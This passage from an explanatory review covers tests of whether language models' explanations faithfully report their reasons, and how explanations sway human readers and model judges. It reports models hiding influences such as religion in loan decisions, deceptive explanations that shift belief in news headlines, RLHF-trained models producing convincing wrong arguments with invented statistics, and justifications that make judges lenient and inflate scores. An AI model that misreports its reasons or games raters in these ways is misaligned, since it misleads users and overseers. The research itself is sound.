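Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, and 50 of them change the answer. The explanations mention 30 of those 50 words, and 190 of the other 950. Then *a* = 30, *b* = 20, *c* = 190 and *d* = 760, so

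φ = (30 × 760 − 20 × 190) / √(50 × 950 × 220 × 780) = 19,000 / 90,283 ≈ 0.21.

On the original test, the same explanations score 30/50, or 60%, even though 190 of the 220 words they mention made no difference to the answer.

Some versions of the original test give even higher scores. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one that divides by all the insertions, including those that didn't change the answer. Since an unchanged answer can't count as a failure, the score is close to perfect whenever few insertions change the answer. Here it would be 1 − 20/1,000, or 98%.

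Dropping the probabilities loses little information. Across the models and prompts in the 2025 study, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the full CCT, compared with 9% for the original test.

### Short explanations, long explanations and F-AUROC

The phi-CCT also has a weakness, because its value depends on how many of the inserted words change the answer. If 500 of the 1,000 words had changed the answer, and the explanations still mentioned 60% of those and 20% of the rest, phi would be 0.41 instead of 0.21, even though the explanations would be no better at picking out influential words.

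When influential words are rare, the phi-CCT also favors short explanations. On ComVE, a dataset in which models have to spot the sentence that violates common sense, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. A model that mentions almost none of the inserted words therefore avoids many irrelevant mentions and misses only a few words that changed the answer.

Siegel and colleagues' remedy is to treat each explanation as a detector of influential words, with a hit rate, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a false-alarm rate, *c*/(*c* + *d*). They asked each instruction-tuned model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each length. F-AUROC is the area under the outer edge of these points, after adding corner points for mentioning nothing and mentioning everything. It is 0.5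 if the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 if the explanations of some length mention every influential word and no others.

With only one point, the area is 0.5 + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2. The table shows this area for the worked case, an invented set of shorter explanations, and the trick of repeating the input.

| Explanations | Decisive words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Original test | Phi-CCT | Area from this point alone |
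| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked case | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Terser | 15 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Whole input repeated | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 1.00 | Undefined | 0.50 |

The terser explanations miss 70% of the decisive words but have the higher phi. (Phi is undefined in the last row because a constant can't correlate with anything.) If one model produced both the worked case and the terser explanations, F-AUROC would combine the two points into an area of 0.72. F-AUROC suits a model that can give a brief or a full account on request.

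### Faithfulness across 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three datasets. Within families, larger models gave more faithful explanations. Every measure of faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the tasks, and the link was strongest for F-AUROC.

This is good news, but people and capable models probably rely on the same reasons in these tasks. In another example, a teacher warns her class to be quiet in a museum, and the model has to judge whether she is trying to have them enjoy the trip. When the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", Qwen changed its answer to contradiction and mentioned "exultantly" in its explanation. A person would have given the same reason, so a model could pass this test by writing what a person would say, without any access to its own reasons. The same model failed in the "greyish"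 example, where hardly anyone would think of mentioning the added word.

If this is how the better models improve, the trend may not extend to influences people would disapprove of, such as religion in a loan decision. Siegel and colleagues make a similar point about deception and power-seeking, and call for tests in which a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

The test is also rather narrow. It inserts only adjectives and adverbs, one at a time, and checks whether the explanation contains the same word or one with the same stem. It would not count "slightly grey" as a mention of "greyish", but it would count "the greyish colour is irrelevant". It also can't detect an added reason when the existing ones are already sufficient. If an applicant already has two reasons for rejection, adding a third may not change the decision, even if the model gives it equal weight.

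### Explanations that help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is based on the idea that an explanation should help someone predict what a model will do next if it reports the model's real criteria. Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models are misled by fewer hints. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether reasoning is faithful.

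The study used real records about patients, employees, bank customers and others, along with a set of driving dilemmas. A model might read that a man in his forties has a certain kind of chest pain and normal blood pressure, decide whether he has heart disease, and explain why. Five other models then tried to predict its decision on a similar case, which differed in at most two features, such as age. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If *A* is the accuracy of these predictions, the normalised gain is

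(*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without).

The denominator is the share of predictions that were wrong before the explanations were given. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. This is a net figure, since some explanations will also turn right predictions into wrong ones.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations corrected 11.0% to 36.5% of the predictors' errors, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas. Even with the explanation, all five predictors were wrong about 5.8% to 15.1% of the time for the ten models with reported figures.

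To check whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This is some evidence that models draw on knowledge about themselves that other models lack. But the replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another good model could have supplied.

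These findings are compatible with the unmentioned influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A model might decide 960 of 1,000 loan applications on debt and credit history alone, while religion changes the outcome of the other 40. An explanation that cites only the finances would help a reader predict most of the model's decisions, but it would hide the influence of religion in all 40 cases. For an auditor, that consistent omission may matter more than a large average gain in prediction.

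The results on model size are harder to reconcile. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations improved with size among the open Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, much as Siegel and colleagues had, but found no clear trend among proprietary models. Size may stop helping once a model is reasonably capable. The two studies also used different tests. Siegel and colleagues checked whether an explanation mentioned a single inserted word, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* checked whether it gave criteria that carry over to a new case.

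Another option is to ask the model which change would alter its answer, and then make that change. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the changes models suggest don't always alter the answer. To solve this, one can sample several suggestions and keep one that does. The user then has a tested fact about the model's behaviour on one input, instead of an unsupported report.

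### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. A model might compute its answer in one way and its explanation in another, and the two could still match. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that results varied widely between tests, with between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passing on *e-SNLI*.

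Siegel and colleagues reply that changing the input reveals something about how the model reaches its answer. If adding "greyish" changes the answer, the answer depends on that word in that context, and researchers can compare the explanation with this fact. They add that looking inside the network is not guaranteed to work. One method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal values picked up unrelated features in many cases.

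Failing a faithfulness test is strong evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because it left out something that changed the answer. Passing is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a model can name the right word just because a person would. Some of the disagreement between tests is expected because they measure different things. Several damage the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others check whether the reasoning mentions an influence. Readers can therefore learn very little from a pass unless they know which test was used.

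Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They don't claim it measures faithfulness either. A model could rely heavily on "greyish" both to choose its answer and to write its explanation, yet never mention the word in that explanation.

They also argue that a model can't be expected to report a bias it doesn't recognise. That is fair if the question is whether the model is being dishonest, but a rejected loan applicant who isn't told about the bias is just as uninformed whether or not the model recognised it.

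### Randomness, sensitive prompts and odd sentences

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise several practical problems with testing explanations by editing the input. Models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the edit. Even removing a comma is sometimes enough to change an answer. Edited text may also be so unnatural that the model behaves unusually.

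Siegel and colleagues removed most of the randomness by always taking the most probable next token, but people don't normally use these models that way. Arcuschin and colleagues instead relied on large numbers of pairs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much randomness matters by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

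Sensitivity to small edits is a more serious problem for word-insertion tests. If almost any adjective before "building" would have changed Qwen's answer, then the colour was not the reason, and an accurate explanation would have to state that the answer was unstable. Researchers could test this by inserting several unrelated adjectives in the same place. Whatever the result, Qwen's second explanation is misleading, because it treats the sweeping as decisive when the sweeping had left the question open before.

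Unnatural edits are easier to reduce. Siegel and colleagues' 2024 study produced sentences such as "A takeout person is in front of a brick wall," even after a model had filtered out the strangest ones. Their 2025 study kept only the most natural 5% of insertions, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoided the problem by using real records.

All these tests also lack a known right answer to check against, since nobody knows the true reasons behind an ordinary decision. Arcuschin and colleagues addressed this by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed it to apply a bias secretly in 40 cases and to state the bias openly in another 40. Their method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. A model told to hide a bias may write differently from one that fails to mention an influence without being told to, so the method's success rate could differ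 for uninstructed omissions.

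## What misleading explanations do to readers and raters

An explanation can make readers more willing to accept any answer, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To separate these effects, an experiment must include both right and wrong answers and report how often people accept each. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, and of wrong answers from 50% to 65%. People now accept more answers but are no better at telling right from wrong, because the gap between the two rates is still 10 percentage points.

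### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, had correctly answered science and maths problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Few of them could check the answers. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement.

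One group of 25 saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
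| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their numbers don't really support this, since the gap was larger with every kind of explanation than with none. Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest for the group that saw only answers, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% for the other groups. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer, but if so, the explanations did inform them a little.

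Two-sided explanations look best because they lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones. However, each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times. A simple 95% interval for the effect of two-sided explanations on acceptance of wrong answers runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7, so their advantage is promising but unproven.

After each judgement, participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated one-sided explanations helpful most often (83%) and full traces least often (56.5%), even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards.

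These ratings also went with large differences in how often people caught errors. Let *p* be the share of answers that participants accepted, *f* the false-trust rate and *a* the accuracy of their judgements. The share of wrong answers that they accepted is then

*pf* / (*pf* + *a* − *p*(1 − *f*)).

For traces rated helpful, *p* = 0.867, *f* = 0.439 and *a* = 0.558, which gives 84%. The other values in the table come from the same calculation.

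| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted, explanation rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted, explanation rated unhelpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | 84% | 22% |
| Summary of the trace | 71% | 18% |
| One-sided | 60% | 50% |
| Two-sided | 45% | 50% |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted almost everything, including 89% of the right answers. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, so they were much better at telling the two apart. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to believe it. Either way, a developer who kept the traces users rated helpful would keep the ones associated with the worst error detection. Two-sided explanations didn't have this problem.

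### Readers with evidence of their own

People often have some evidence besides the model's explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from short profiles either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw its explanation, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

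Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, though the researchers had expected it to fall as persuasion increased. Only the neutral explanations clearly made people follow the predictions significantly more often than when they saw predictions alone, and the most extreme style seemed to work less well than the neutral one. The researchers had expected people to follow the predictions more often as the explanations became more persuasive.

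When Marusich and colleagues separated GPT-4o's right predictions from its wrong ones, they found that explanations had raised reliance on the wrong ones at least as much. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs confirmation, but it would help to explain why accuracy stayed flat. If the model is right with probability *a*, and explanations raise reliance by *r* on right predictions and *w* on wrong ones, accuracy changes by

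*ar* − (1 − *a*)*w*.

When 70% of predictions are right (*a* = 70%), a 5-point rise in reliance on both right and wrong predictions improves accuracy by only 2 points, which is hard to detect. If reliance rises by 2 points on right predictions and 5 on wrong ones, the benefit disappears.

Explanations can even sway people on matters of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). For each of 100 questions, people rated the right answer and a wrong one, each shown with arguments for it, against it or both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was "bedroom", and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms.

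| Arguments shown | Social questions: right | Wrong | Gap | General questions: right | Wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers. Oddly, arguments for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling something obvious "plausible" implies some doubt about it. Differences between the new and earlier raters could also have contributed.

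The researchers collected another 13,600 ratings from 17 language models. Supporting arguments raised the models' ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points on average, depending on the model group and question set. They raised ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, so the models also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Two-sided arguments therefore seemed to help people with exam problems but made them worse at common-sense questions. Readers' knowledge probably explains much of this difference. In the exam study, participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 61.5% when they saw two-sided explanations. For those who thought they could solve the problem given more time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. These subgroups were small, but the pattern makes sense, because an objection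 can inform readers who don't know the answer but can only mislead those who do.

### Explanations for false verdicts on the news

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines how explanations affect belief in news headlines. The 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, covered 1,192 participants, apparently including those who judged trivia. The published results cover the 589 who judged headlines.

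Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is true", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Both groups received both honest and false verdicts. To explain a false verdict on a false headline, the researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is true because…". They didn't ask it to be persuasive, but they filtered the results for quality, so these explanations were probably better than GPT-3's typical ones.

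False verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing because it measures the size of the change regardless of direction. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards "definitely true" but three points towards "definitely false". If people's first ratings were mostly right, false verdicts had more room to change them. Comparing false verdicts with and without explanations is fairer, since both push beliefs in the same direction.

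Deceptive explanations did significantly less to make people believe false headlines when they were logically invalid, but the researchers found no significant difference for true headlines. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. For example, "This headline is true because the newspaper is popular" is invalid, even if the newspaper is popular.

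Participants who scored higher on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge.

### What helps readers notice errors

Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong ones. Providing sources, which developers can do deliberately, had a similar benefit.

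Expertise may help too. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) had 20 people compare model-written explanations of loan and diabetes predictions with explanations built from fixed templates. AI experts found the model-written ones less factually accurate than the templates, while laypeople found them more accurate. But even the three most consistent experts barely agreed on factual accuracy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02. Two of Kunz and Kuhlmann's three raters also missed the faulty search pattern despite their expertise.

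Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Danry and colleagues describe earlier work in which limiting access to the advice reduced overreliance on it, although people found the task more demanding. A simpler approach is to show no explanation. This worked best for common-sense questions and for people who already knew the answer to an exam problem, but worst for people who couldn't solve the exam problem.

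None of this helps much when an explanation misreports the model's reasons, since the explanation's facts and logic may still be sound. A study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues found that people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones when they saw the two kinds separately.

### Model judges and ordinary explanations

Ajwani and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer could make that answer more convincing. Marusich and colleagues' results with neutral explanations suggest that ordinary explanations can influence people too. The clearest comparison of the two kinds comes from models that judge other models' answers. Developers use these judges to score systems and provide rewards in training.

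*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that process images and text. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers kept each answer the same and added a plain justification, a step-by-step rationale, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

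| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 |
| Step-by-step rationale | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 |

Persuasive writing did not mislead the judges more on average. Three models, two of which were also judges, rated how rhetorical each of the 41 techniques was, and their ratings did not correlate with how much the techniques misled the judges. Threats and dense information were at opposite ends of this scale but had nearly the same effect.

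Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out what had changed. It separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong, *d′*, from its threshold for accepting an answer, *c*. If *C* is the share of wrong answers it rejects and *I* the share of right answers it rejects, then

*d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*I*) and *c* = ½[*z*(*C*) + *z*(*I*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve. A lower *c* means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Using the average rates for simplicity, adding a plain justification changes *d′* from 0.54 to 0.61 and *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges were no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones by this measure, but they became much more lenient. The researchers found the same pattern when they calculated the values for each judge separately.

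This leniency barely shows in the judges' overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because they accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But it can greatly inflate a model's score. If a model gets half of such questions right, the average rates imply that the judges would accept about 67% of its answers without justifications and 79% with plain justifications, so it would appear to improve by 12 points without getting any more answers right.

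Explanations had this effect only when they supported the particular answer being judged. Generic text that looked like an explanation made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. The effect also persisted when the judges usually knew the answer. On a set of easy questions that they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

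Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main set when explanations were present, though explanations misled Luna on a separate set. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point, so developers would need to test such instructions on the judge they plan to use.

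### Preference training and convincing errors

If raters like explanations that don't help, preference training can teach a model to write more of them. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues (2022) studied smaller models trained to explain their answers and found that people's ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to how much it helped a model do the task. An explanation that helps a model may not help a person, but the result is another reason not to treat ratings as a measure of usefulness.

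*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how preference training affects errors. The most common form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a version of Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choices. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the other task, a coding model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

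The researchers trained the story model with rewards based either on human judgements of similar arguments or on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the coding model for passing two simple tests, similar to the ones people wrote in a pilot study. The last two columns below cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

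| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. People also tried just as hard as before, spending the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time on the programs.

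Before training, the story model's wrong arguments were often easy to catch. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It once made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all those tests.

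Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code, repeated part of the training, and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the story, so it had no way to check whether an answer was right but could still reward an argument for sounding good.

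Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full stories. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories accounted for most of the improvement.

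They didn't repeat the human part of the study, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for the models Wen and colleagues trained. But it is poor evidence about preference training in general. A model trained on full stories might also become more convincing when it is wrong, but nobody appears to have measured this.

In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend their setup as realistic. They point out that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that human raters with limited time can't check long documents either. The second point is a good one, because raters who can't check an answer may well reward the most convincing argument. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward model couldn't see the story.

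The programming result holds up better. Training cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. However, the result rests on only 10 evaluators, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). The model also wrote programs rather than explanations. Its results are evidence that training on an imperfect reward can make errors harder to catch, but they don't establish that ordinary preference training makes explanations more misleading.

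## What instruction data from many domains teach a model about explaining

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already had instruction fine-tuning, so the model tends to explain in certain ways before anyone rates its answers. The Alpaca dataset is convenient for tracing these tendencies because its instructions, its answers and the code that produced them are public.

### How Stanford built Alpaca

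The method comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks as examples. They showed GPT-3, a base model, eight instructions at a time and had it continue the list. For each new instruction, GPT-3 then wrote an input if one was needed, such as a sentence to classify, and then an answer. For classification tasks, it wrote a label first and then an input to fit it. The researchers added the new instructions to the pool of examples for later rounds, until they had 52,445 new ones.

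*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model. The model was given three seed tasks at a time and extended the list to 20, writing each instruction and its answer together. This produced 52,002 examples (the count given in *MoDS*, 2023) for less than $500.

*Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the full request given to text-davinci-003. The request limited instructions to tasks that a GPT model could do, and answers to under 100 words. One of the seed tasks shown was to recommend a film and give the reason. The example answer was *The Shawshank Redemption*, because it is "an excellent movie that is both moving and inspiring", so text-davinci-003 had at least one human-written example in which the reason was a matter of taste.

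The filters in Stanford Alpaca's published code mostly check the wording of the instruction, and none checks whether the answer is right or the explanation sound. They remove instructions that have three words or fewer, mention things like images or music, or begin with "Write a program". They also remove any instruction that overlaps too much with an existing one, with overlap measured by the longest series of words the two share in the same order.

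In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023), Peng, Li and colleagues kept Alpaca's instructions but had GPT-4 answer each once. Kunz and Kuhlmann examined these answers.

### What the training rewards

Call the model that wrote the answers the teacher and the model in training the student. Let *x* be the instruction with any input, and let *y*₁ to *y*_T be the tokens of the teacher's answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

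*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

This loss is the negative sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, so it falls as the student assigns the teacher's text a higher probability. Wang and colleagues excluded the instruction tokens from the loss. *StatLLaMA* (2026) notes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective and differs only in its data.

If the teacher writes an answer *a* and then an explanation *z*, the sum splits in two:

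log *p*_θ(*a*, *z* | *x*) = log *p*_θ(*a* | *x*) + log *p*_θ(*z* | *x*, *a*).

In GPT-4's reply about atoms, "False" is one or two tokens long and the explanation is dozens, so most of the sum comes from the explanation.

In the earlier question about whether a litre of water or of oil weighs more, suppose the student picks water only because the question mentions it first, while the teacher's explanation is "Water is denser." If the student gives that sentence a probability of 20%, the loss on it is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training might raise the probability to 80%, which cuts the loss to 0.22 and leaves 20% for all other explanations, including the truthful one about word order. The loss would be the same if the student had chosen water because of its density, so any gain in faithfulness would be indirect.

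### A teacher that avoids opinion

If OpenAI's training did discourage GPT-4 from expressing bias, a student that imitates GPT-4 should also volunteer few opinions. Students of different teachers should then differ in how often they volunteer opinions, however many domains their data cover. The two versions of Alpaca would be ideal for testing this because they share their instructions. Peng and colleagues compared students of the two versions on 252 new instructions, but they didn't ask raters about opinion. On harmlessness, raters mostly saw a tie, with the student of text-davinci-003 slightly ahead.

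There is better evidence that student models learn restraint in general from a teacher model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models on answers from ChatGPT. With more of this data, the student models wrote less toxic text because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. Declining is probably easier to copy than leaving an unsupported word like "rewarding" out of an otherwise factual explanation.

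### Easy instructions

Training data built from easy questions should contain few explanations that defend wrong answers, so the student model has few to imitate. But the data also contain few examples of what to do when an answer is doubtful, so the student may not learn to explain hard questions well.

Kunz and Kuhlmann attribute the easiness of Alpaca to its machine-written instructions, but the data from *Self-Instruct* are a reason for caution. GPT-3 wrote both the instructions and the answers in that dataset, yet when one of the researchers checked 200 examples, only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable (95% interval 51–65%). Some of the errors came from the inputs, of which 79% were appropriate. Still, a model can evidently write tasks that it can't do. If GPT-4's answers in Alpaca are mostly right, that is probably due at least as much to GPT-4's ability as to the easy questions.

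### Learning when to explain

Instruction data from many domains include some questions that need an explanation and some that don't, so a student trained on them should learn to explain selectively, even on kinds of tasks absent from its training data. A student trained on a single task has less chance to learn when to explain, and may apply that task's templates to everything else.

Gudibande and colleagues' measurements of style support part of this. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 answers from other sources. They compared each student's output with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt and used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough ceiling.

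| Measure | LLaMA before fine-tuning | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The table is good evidence that the student learned which prompts call for a list and which call for a long answer, almost as well as its teacher's consistency allowed. The table doesn't measure whether the items in those lists were true or relevant.

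### Fewer errors to defend

If a student model becomes more accurate but explains its answers in the same way, its explanations of wrong answers should become rarer in proportion to its errors. The gain in accuracy would not affect explanations that misreport the reasons for right answers.

For factual questions, though, training on the broad ChatGPT data lowered measured accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues also made a narrow dataset of 6,000 examples, in which ChatGPT wrote and answered questions like those in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

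| Student | No fine-tuning | Broad data | Narrow data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. The broad data didn't improve coding or general knowledge scores either. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and so penalises chatty replies. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style conflicts with the tests.

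A change in how often the student explains its answers could matter more than a change of a few points in its accuracy. Suppose the 7B model explains 20% of its wrong answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards (invented figures). If its error rate rises from 83% to 90%, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer with an explanation rises from 17% to 63%. Almost all of that increase comes from explaining more often.

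### Confidence without the knowledge behind it

On 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models had copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that raters without expertise or time missed the errors.

In one of their examples, the models had to explain how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT correctly answered that they add a "critic", a second network that estimates how good a situation is, which makes learning less erratic. The student's answer had the same structure, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary. But the first difference it listed was that actor-critic methods have a single critic, whereas standard REINFORCE has a separate one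 for each action. In fact, standard REINFORCE has no critic. A reader who didn't already know this couldn't tell from the answer's form that it was wrong.

Larger base models closed the gap in knowledge, while more imitation data didn't, so the danger should depend on how far the student lags behind its teacher. These 2023 students were weak by today's standards, so the measured size of the effect describes models of that period. The argument still applies whenever a developer trains a small model on a much stronger model's explanations.

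### Facts that the student doesn't know

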